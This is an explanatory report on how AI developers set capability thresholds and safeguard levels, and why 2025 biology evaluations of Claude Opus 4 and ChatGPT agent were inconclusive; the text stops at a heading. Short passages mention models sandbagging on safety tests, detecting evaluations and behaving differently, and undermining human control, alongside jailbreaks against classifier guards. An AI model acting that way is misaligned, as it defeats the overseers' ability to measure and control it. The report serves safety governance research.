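# Precautionary safeguard levels for AI models whose capability evaluations are inconclusive

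## Capability thresholds, safeguard levels and dangerous-capability tests

In May 2025 Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. It had built those safeguards for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 was one of them. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if later testing cleared the model.

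This is called precautionary activation. A developer releases a new model with the safeguards meant for more dangerous models, although nobody has shown that the new model is that dangerous. OpenAI did the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The practice can look like sound conditional approval, with strong protections standing in for a test result that nobody can yet obtain, or like a way to ship a product before anyone has finished evaluating it. Which it is depends on what the developers promised beforehand, how good their tests and safeguards are, and whether they later establish how dangerous the model is.

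### If-then commitments

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. According to its later review of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it wanted to bind itself to guard against dangers that did not exist yet but might arrive quickly, so it made if-then commitments: if a model reaches capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives a typical example. If a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer adds tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring.

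OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated one. California, New York and the European Union have begun to press developers to write down such frameworks, but most of the content remains voluntary. Each company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

The X in the formula is a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will need stronger safeguards. The Y is a safeguard level, a defined package of protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic calls its packages AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models until Opus 4, and ASL-3 and ASL-4 are progressively stricter. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of danger it tracks.

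### Where the thresholds lie

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force when Opus 4 came out, and OpenAI had published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the month before. Seven of their thresholds matter for the cases that follow.

| Threshold | The ability, in plain words | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 (Anthropic) | Significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them | ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft |
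| CBRN-4 (Anthropic) | Substantially improving the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme that already has experts | ASL-4 protection, which Anthropic had yet to spell out |
| AI R&D-4 (Anthropic) | Doing all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 protection against theft, plus a written case on how Anthropic has contained the risks from a model pursuing goals it should not have |
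| High, biology and chemistry (OpenAI) | Giving novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create known biological or chemical threats | Misuse safeguards before release, and security controls, at the High standard |
| Critical, biology and chemistry (OpenAI) | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the engineering of a biological threat with no human step | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards at the Critical standard |
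| High, cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Removing the bottlenecks that limit hacking, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | As for High in biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
| Critical, cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devising and executing new kinds of attack from nothing more than a high-level goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards at the Critical standard |

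OpenAI's two capability levels, High and Critical, differ in kind. A High capability makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly easier, where "severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical capability creates a new way of causing such harm, with no ready precedent. It therefore calls for safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

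None of these definitions contains a number that a test could check. They rely almost entirely on words like "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantially", and this vagueness causes some of the later trouble with inconclusive tests. Anthropic has tried to make its own terms more precise. For CBRN-3, it considers attackers with funding, up to a year to spend and no specialist expertise, and compares what they could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. For CBRN-4, it asks whether a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists could approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. But it concedes in the policy's footnotes that the CBRN-3 comparison is hard to make in practice and that it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a confidential list of worrying capabilities instead.

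Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a full rewrite that took effect in February, replaces the numbered threshold names used in 2025 with descriptions. CBRN-3 roughly corresponds to "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" and CBRN-4 to the "novel" equivalent. Anthropic committed to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections under the new policy.

### What a safeguard level contains

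A safeguard level has two halves. The half that deals with misuse governs what people can get out of the model through the developer's own products. At ASL-2, this mainly meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests. At ASL-3, Anthropic added classifier guards, which are separate models that scan the main model's inputs and outputs and block a defined class of harmful content. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. ASL-3 should prevent a user from extracting extensive step-by-step help towards a working weapon. Anthropic was explicit that it did not aim to stop every leak. For example, someone who extracts the chemical formula of sarin from Claude gains little, because the formula is easy to find elsewhere.

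The other half protects the model's weights. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers, and by the end they hold nearly everything that makes the model capable. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines, without classifiers guarding it or anyone monitoring its use. The thief can also train away the model's refusals, which is probably easy. The protections against misuse therefore depend on keeping the weights secure.

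ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 security should hold against much more serious ones, including organised criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most employees. It does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or insiders with privileged access to the weights. Anthropic leaves out targeted state attacks because further testing should confirm that the model would not help such attackers much. ASL-3 is therefore adequate only for a model that Anthropic has determined is below the next capability threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, but it did rule out the need for ASL-4.

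### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

The most direct experiment is an uplift trial. Uplift is how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. Researchers give one group the model and a comparable group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results.

Researchers studying weapons capabilities mostly cannot set participants the real task. Bengio and colleagues point out that carrying out or publishing such a study may inadvertently breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and that the findings may themselves be dangerous to share. Researchers instead use proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that require similar skills, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria. Early trials found no uplift, or small effects that chance could mostly explain. These results offer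 limited reassurance because the trials had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and used models that were soon outdated.

Trials with people are also slow, so developers rely heavily on automated question sets. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon through acquiring, growing and preparing the agent to releasing it, and include questions on fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Testers compare a model's score with an expert baseline, which is the performance of human specialists on the same questions. Models already did well by this measure in 2025. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Yet a novice with excellent advice still has to find equipment, obtain regulated materials and perform delicate work by hand. Experts disagree about how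 much protection those barriers still provide.

Automated tests are therefore better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. A model that cannot answer the questions very probably cannot guide a beginner through the work, but one that can answer them may or may not be able to. A canary threshold is a test score below which testers take the dangerous capability to be absent, while a score above it is inconclusive. OpenAI sets a similar "indicative threshold" for its automated tests, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. If a model reaches that score, OpenAI can order what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators.

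Deep dives can also include red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for weaknesses. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a red team can adapt to the model it is testing. The results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds they get and what tools the model can use, and a team may find no weaknesses even when some exist.

All of these methods measure only the abilities that testers manage to draw out of the model, a process called elicitation. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic's policy calls for tests on versions of the model without the safety training that could mask its abilities, because it assumes that some attackers will get around that training, for instance by stealing the model. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software, but still treats the result as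 a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations under its original policy lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do.

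Developers report the results in a system card, the document they publish with a model on its tests and safeguards.

### Ruled out, reached or not settled

Testing can rule out a capability threshold, show that the model has reached it, or be inconclusive. Ruling out a threshold means showing with enough evidence that the model is below it. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and concluded that ASL-3 was unnecessary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed there. OpenAI released Astra with strengthened protections two days later, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026).

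If the tests support neither conclusion, the evaluation is inconclusive. Opus 4 was in this position when Anthropic released it. So was Astra for some weeks before September, while OpenAI had assessed only that it might reach Critical. "Inconclusive" describes the state of the evidence and does not mean that the model is moderately dangerous. The model may be well above the threshold or comfortably below it, and the developer has to choose safeguards without knowing which. Anthropic's 2025 policy was to act as though such a model had crossed the threshold.

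Even deciding whether a capability has been ruled out or is still unsettled takes judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. Another company could have called the same evidence inconclusive.

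There are reasons to expect more of these cases. Anthropic wrote in the same month that thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated, and described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. It had also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

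Anthropic was not the only developer to take this approach. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 multiple companies released models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Besides Opus 4, they name OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5-Thinking, both of which OpenAI treated as High without what it called "definitive evidence". They also include Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. Google places this alert ahead of the threshold itself, and it added mitigations in response. The developers made these decisions about their own products, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for anyone to validate a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release. There are still few outside assessments of whether companies keep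 to their frameworks.

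## The rules for a model that cannot be shown to be below a threshold

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had written rules for a model that reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic's rules also set a default for a model that may or may not have reached one. Such a default determines whether the developer may treat a model as safe enough until someone demonstrates the dangerous ability, or must treat it as dangerous until the developer has demonstrated that the ability is missing.

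### Anthropic's procedure, step by step

Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before Opus 4 came out. It starts with a preliminary assessment, in which Anthropic compares a model with the last one it tested thoroughly. If the model is "notably more capable", Anthropic must run a full assessment. A model qualifies in either of two ways:

- It shows a gain of four times or more in effective compute on automated tests in risky fields. Effective compute combines the computing power that goes into training with the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both gives a fourfold gain.
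- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and supporting software have accumulated. Anthropic goes by the calendar here because it has no better measure.

The two triggers are met about equally often. Anthropic estimates that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power behind leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year, while algorithms became about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Together, at those rates, they produce a fourfold gain in a little under seven months. Small upgrades add up because each new model is always compared with the last fully tested one. If a model meets neither condition, Anthropic need not test it further, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can still order a full assessment.

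The full assessment asks whether the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in the techniques that outsiders could use to improve it. To answer yes, Anthropic has to make four showings:

1. On threat models, it must make a compelling case that it has mapped the likeliest and most damaging routes to harm: who the attackers are, how they would proceed and where they would need the model's help. It must also argue that no route it has left untested carries a substantial amount of risk.
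2. On evaluations, it must produce strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. It has to explain the results and check that a low score reflects the model and not a badly designed test.
3. On elicitation, its researchers must try to get useful help out of the model with the resources a realistic attacker would have, and fail.
4. On forecasting, it must estimate whether more training and better elicitation will raise the scores before the next full round of tests. Informal estimates are enough, because nobody yet has a reliable method.

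Anthropic wants a model to test some margin below the threshold, since someone might steal the model or fine-tune it in the months after testing. It no longer specifies how large that margin should be. Its first policy, in 2023, included a sixfold buffer. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise figure.

Staff then write a Capability Report, in which they must argue affirmatively that the model is far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument succeeds. Before a release, they share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults, but neither has a vote under the policy at this point. Ideally the whole process takes about a month.

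If Anthropic cannot show that a model is below a threshold, it must act as though the model has passed it. For a model at ASL-2, this means putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirming that the model does not need ASL-4.

Anthropic must assess the safeguards separately. For misuse, it must show that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help, and that it would find and fix any jailbreak quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in catastrophic risk. It must also decide in advance what evidence would show that the system is working acceptably. For theft, it must base its defences on an explicit account of who might attack and how, follow recognised security standards and plan independent audits. It expects this work to occupy 5 to 10% of its employees. The red-teaming has no required number of hours or limit on successful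 attacks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer again decide, this time based on a Safeguards Report, and the safeguards must be re-approved at least once a year.

The check on the next level up uses the same four showings, applied to thresholds for which ASL-3 would be too weak. For weapons, that means CBRN-4. Anthropic may release a model under ASL-3 only after confirming that the model is far enough below the next threshold, and in May 2025 it had not yet specified what ASL-4 involved. So Anthropic could add safeguards and release a model if it could not rule out CBRN-3, but the policy gave it no way to release one if it could not rule out CBRN-4 either.

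If ASL-3 was not ready in time, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were not good enough, it would have to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also have to pause training on any model of comparable or greater ability until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely need these stricter steps.

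### Proving that an ability is missing

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic used tests it had specified in advance. In October 2024, it replaced them with the requirement to make an affirmative case, because a fixed list of tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early.

Under the new requirement, an ambiguous result can move a model to a higher safeguard level. Suppose a model does very well on a set of virology questions. As the previous section explained, this is weak evidence that it could guide a beginner through making a weapon. But Anthropic now has to prove that the model lacks this ability, and the high score removes Anthropic's best argument for keeping it at ASL-2, so the model moves up. If Anthropic had to prove danger before acting, the model would stay at ASL-2.

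Requiring a company to show that its model lacks a dangerous capability also improves its incentives for testing. Weak tests find less, which benefits a company that acts only on proof of danger. Under this requirement, they lead only to a stricter safeguard level. But Anthropic's policy does not define "strong evidence" or a "compelling case", and the people who run Anthropic judge whether it has met its burden. The pressure to release a model can still affect that judgement, even if it no longer affects the design of the tests.

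In footnote 9 of the policy, Anthropic said there might be "a substantial period" when models were "not demonstrably close" to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction. It would apply the stricter safeguards during that period. So before it released Opus 4, Anthropic had accepted that it might protect some models more heavily than they needed.

The policy sets no deadline for ending such a period. Once the stricter safeguards are in place, Anthropic has no duty to find out whether the model ever needed them.

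### A failed showing or an early choice

A developer must adopt the stricter level if it tries and fails to show that a model is below the threshold. It can also adopt that level voluntarily before finishing the assessment, perhaps because it prefers extra safeguards to a delay. Anthropic's policy does not forbid this. The conditions for release are the same in both cases, because a model that Anthropic has not shown to be below CBRN-3 needs ASL-3 safeguards and a finding that ASL-4 is unnecessary.

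The two cases differ in how much anyone knows about the model. A developer that tried and failed to show the model was below the threshold has looked hard and found the evidence insufficient. If the developer instead adopted the safeguards early, "we could not rule it out" may mean only that nobody had finished checking.

Anthropic's account of Opus 4 fits the mandatory route better. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company ran expert red-teaming, virology tasks, bioweapons acquisition trials and tests of evading DNA-order screening, and could not rule out uplift at the ASL-3 level. Under the policy, that finding makes ASL-3 compulsory. Yet Anthropic called the step a precaution and said it had not finished determining the model's status, which makes the step sound more like a choice. Footnote 9 is ambiguous in the same way, because Anthropic wrote that it would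 "choose" to implement safeguards where the main text requires it to.

### OpenAI's framework has no such default

Before a release that could plausibly reach a new threshold, OpenAI runs its automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. A score above an indicative threshold does not settle the matter, because the group also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can then do one of three things:

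- find that the model has crossed the threshold, and recommend the matching safeguards
- find that it has not, and recommend no further action
- ask for a deep dive to gather more evidence.

OpenAI does not say what happens if the deep dive is inconclusive too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, also notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests, so an outsider cannot tell from it which scores would raise the question.

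Some clauses come close to requiring precaution. If a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards before making a formal finding, but this is a weaker promise than having them ready at release. OpenAI also considers sandbagging, where a model does worse on safety tests than it would in real use. One response it lists is to assume a conservative upper bound for the model's ability, which is precautionary but doesn't cover sources of doubt other than sandbagging.

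OpenAI requires safeguards during development even for models that it only forecasts will reach the Critical level, but it has no equivalent rule for High. It therefore did more than its framework clearly required when it treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5-Thinking as High without definitive evidence.

OpenAI has since used language much closer to Anthropic's. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. The rules for determining thresholds in OpenAI's framework contain no "cannot rule out" test.

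The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone they designate) appoints the group's members and makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse one.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

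Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels and checks for them with "early warning evaluations". In the February 2025 version of its framework, these evaluations have an alert threshold, which a model can reach while still some way short of the critical level. Reaching the alert threshold means that the model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model from August 2025, met two alert thresholds with different outcomes. In cybersecurity, it solved all 13 medium challenges in a test of autonomous attacks but only 3 of the 13 hard ones, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists the critical levels as not reached. A developer can therefore still conclude that a model is below a critical level after it meets an alert threshold.

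Google DeepMind found that the model gave uplift at some stages of some routes to harm with CBRN weapons, and concluded that it needed further study to say whether the model had reached the critical level. A model reaches that level if it gives an attacker with few resources enough significant help to substantially increase their ability to cause a mass-casualty event. In the meantime, Google DeepMind took a "precautionary approach". It added measures to block dangerous answers, monitored use and restricted abusive accounts. It also relied on an internal safety case, a structured argument that these measures dealt with the risks it had identified. Its security already met the standard for the critical level. Its internal Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decision.

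Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company, after an alert, to assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards. But if Google DeepMind judges the risk acceptable and the model still distant from the critical level, it may instead update the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was set too low, but it also lets the company change the threshold after it has triggered an alert.

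The framework's rules for accepting risk cover models that the assessment indicates have reached a level and models that it indicates have not, but they provide no separate default for a model like Deep Think. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (July 2026), Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that the company would not launch a model at a critical level without appropriate mitigations, and that no model had reached one. Her statements also provide no default for a model whose evaluation is inconclusive.

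One newer threshold explicitly covers uncertain cases. Google DeepMind has added "tracked" levels for less severe risks, and a model reaches the one for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

All three developers also take their competitors into account. Anthropic and OpenAI may lower their requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection, although OpenAI promises to stay more protective than that competitor. Google DeepMind considers whether similar models are already public when it judges how much risk its own release would add.

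### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must include a safety margin that allows for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that testers have failed to draw out its full ability, or that people will get around the safeguards. A developer should go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with the margin included.

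Under the Code, an inconclusive evaluation is a reason for a wider margin. Unlike Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Code does not set a particular safeguard level for such cases. The developer chooses the margin and has to justify it to the EU's AI Office.

### Revisions up to late 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists new versions of its framework from September 2025 and April 2026. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes assessments against both critical and tracked levels.

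OpenAI has moved more slowly. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices line up with the EU Code and Californian law, which said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it would revise the framework. In April 2025, it had said it expected to do so before any model reached Critical. When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, it still linked to its April 2025 announcement of the framework.

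| Rules | Who must prove what | Who decides | What follows from "not settled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic must show that the model is far enough below the threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | ASL-3 safeguards, and a check that ASL-4 is unnecessary |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed burden; the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence | Chief executive or a designate; the board can reverse the decision | Possibly a deep dive; no automatic High safeguards, but extra safeguards if OpenAI forecasts Critical |
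| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No fixed burden; an alert obliges the company to investigate | An internal governance body | A response plan, usually with safeguards, or an updated alert threshold |
| EU Code, July 2025 | The developer must show that the risk is acceptable with a safety margin | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | A reason for a wider margin; no set safeguard level |

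## Biological weapons: why the tests on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were inconclusive

To keep Claude Opus 4 at ASL-2 in May 2025, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below CBRN-3. It tried to show this almost entirely with biology tests, because it prioritizes the risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. For chemical weapons, it relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and it does not publish those results.

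Most of these were "rule-out" tests, on which a strong score mostly leaves open whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic gave less priority to "rule-in" tests, which could show that a model has crossed it but are much harder to run and usually need trials with people.

The testers used versions of each model from different points in training, including some "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic included every version's scores in its capability report, so a worrying result from any version would count.

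### Claude Opus 4

The uplift trial came closest to measuring what the threshold describes. Groups of 8 to 10 outside contractors had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

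The internet group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Its threat analysis had suggested that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, but it did not classify the range in between.

Opus 4's result was therefore within the acceptable range. Every participant, with or without a model, also made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic still judged 2.53 "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Given the size of the groups, this was the right decision, as the arithmetic below shows.

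The upper mark of 5 may have been impossible to reach. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times the internet group's 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the highest ratio Opus 4 could have reached was 4. The trial could then have cleared the model or left the matter open, but by this measure it could not have shown that the model was dangerous.

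The ratio also depends heavily on the grading. Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 times in an earlier trial with Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the figure fell to 1.53 after Deloitte updated its rubric. That drop is about twice the gap between Opus 4's score and the 2.8 mark. Anthropic does not publish the rubric, so outsiders cannot judge which version was better.

Anthropic also ran two long virology tasks. In each, the model used software tools to work through the process of acquiring a virus, on paper and without human help. A score below 50% would rule out the dangerous ability, one above 80% would point to ASL-3, and anything in between called for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.

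Both figures are based on the model's best performance in five attempts. This is generous to the model, because a novice might not be able to tell which of the five answers was the good one. Anthropic makes the same argument about a different biology test, where it preferred the average score.

Deloitte's staff also spent three days questioning the models as an attacker might. They wrote a report on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk, but had no pass mark to judge it against. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside red-teamers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

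The other tests gave a less alarming picture:

| Test | Mark that would raise concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 5 times (2.8 or less is acceptable) | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1 | Above 80% (below 50% rules out) | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Above 80% (below 50% rules out) | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology troubleshooting questions, some with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
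| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Completing the whole task for at least one pathogen | Not completed | Not completed |
| Four sets of practical biology questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Near human level on three |

Opus 4 passed only two of these marks. One was on the troubleshooting questions, where Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts, so passing it no longer meant much. On the knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18, though Anthropic considers the human grading of that test unreliable. None of this shows that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice. But Anthropic needed strong evidence that it could not, and that was very hard to argue given an 83% score on a virology task and the red-teamers' report.

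### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on the same day under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards, although both of its virology scores in the table fall in the middle range, where Anthropic had said it would need additional evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was below the threshold for ruling the capability in, but these scores do not rule it out.

The stronger argument for clearing Sonnet 4 was its similarity to Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared. Deloitte's red-teamers found the two models similar, and both clearly weaker than Opus 4. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70, only a little above Sonnet 3.7's 1.53, and it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the troubleshooting questions. Anthropic had run the uplift trial on an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one. It planned more tests but did not expect them to change the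 result.

This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but it gets riskier with repeated use, because each new model can be only slightly better than the last one cleared while the series as a whole crosses the threshold. Anthropic warned of this problem when discussing its test of creative biology, describing a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes mask the crossing of an important line.

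### A decision made before the results

Anthropic decided on stronger protections for its next leading model well before it launched Opus 4. It had cleared Sonnet 3.7 for ASL-2 earlier in 2025, but people using that model had scored about twice as high as people without it, and Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to put the new protections on its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they might be required, and it wanted to start early on the refinements it expected them to need.

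Anthropic chose ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 in advance, and the tests on the model then failed to show that the safeguards were unnecessary. Choosing early also removed the pressure to finish the evaluation before the launch. That mattered because, as Anthropic explained, models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold.

Ho and Berg, who reviewed the biology tests of eight AI developers, thought Anthropic was "largely justified". They did not find strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. But they could not rule it out either, because the tests revealed little and what they did reveal made the danger plausible.

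### ChatGPT agent

In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* predicted that upcoming models would reach High in biology. It acknowledged that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. OpenAI then placed o3, its reasoning model from April, below High. A month later, it released ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High.

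Little in OpenAI's own question sets separates the two models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives these results for biology:

- On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. Even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40%.
- On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, it had the highest score of any model but remained below 42%, the median of 19 scientists with PhDs.
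- On questions about know-how that specialists rarely write down, every model beat 63%, the score at the 80th percentile of PhD experts. None beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.
- On long written questions covering the five stages from idea to release, both ChatGPT agent and o3 with web browsing scored above 20% at every stage.

A reader could use these scores to argue for either conclusion. The models did better than most experts on one set and worse than a typical expert on another, and OpenAI did not publish the score at which it would have rated a model High.

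#### What the outside evaluators found

Eight staff members at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds many of these tests, tried a helpful-only version. They found it about as good as o3 at most tasks and better at those that involve finding and combining many sources. They thought this gave it some qualitatively new abilities that a malicious user would find particularly useful.

This comparison used few questions. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. o3 had averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs. On another 15 hard virology questions, ChatGPT agent failed just as o3 did. Two virologists spent about ten hours probing the model and noticed that it could handle background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in a single exchange. They considered this a clearer path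 to potential harm.

OpenAI invited seven biosecurity experts to use a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It was close to a specialist at answering questions and weaker at carrying out tasks with tools.

The experts expected the largest benefits, and were most confident of uplift, for graduate students and researchers moving in from other fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. Less experienced users would still need practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could waste months of even a semi-experienced person's time. OpenAI, however, defines High by what a model does for novices.

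#### The trial with novices

OpenAI also ran a trial with people who had no background in biosafety or biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes, one on the toxin abrin and one on anthrax, with 10 to 15 long written answers per quiz. Participants could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and ChatGPT agent for one of them.

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
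|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The figures after the ± are 95% margins. OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations, and concluded that ChatGPT agent did not have one. The data support that conclusion, but the trial could have missed a smaller effect. On the abrin quiz, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15.

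More importantly, the participants used a near-final version of the product with safeguards switched on. If the model refused to answer or a monitor blocked the answer, the quiz score stayed low regardless of the model's capability. OpenAI therefore reports the trial as a test of its safeguards. The trial offers some reassurance about the product, but it can't show whether the underlying model has High capability.

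Even so, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven AI companies in July 2025, credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

#### "Definitive evidence"

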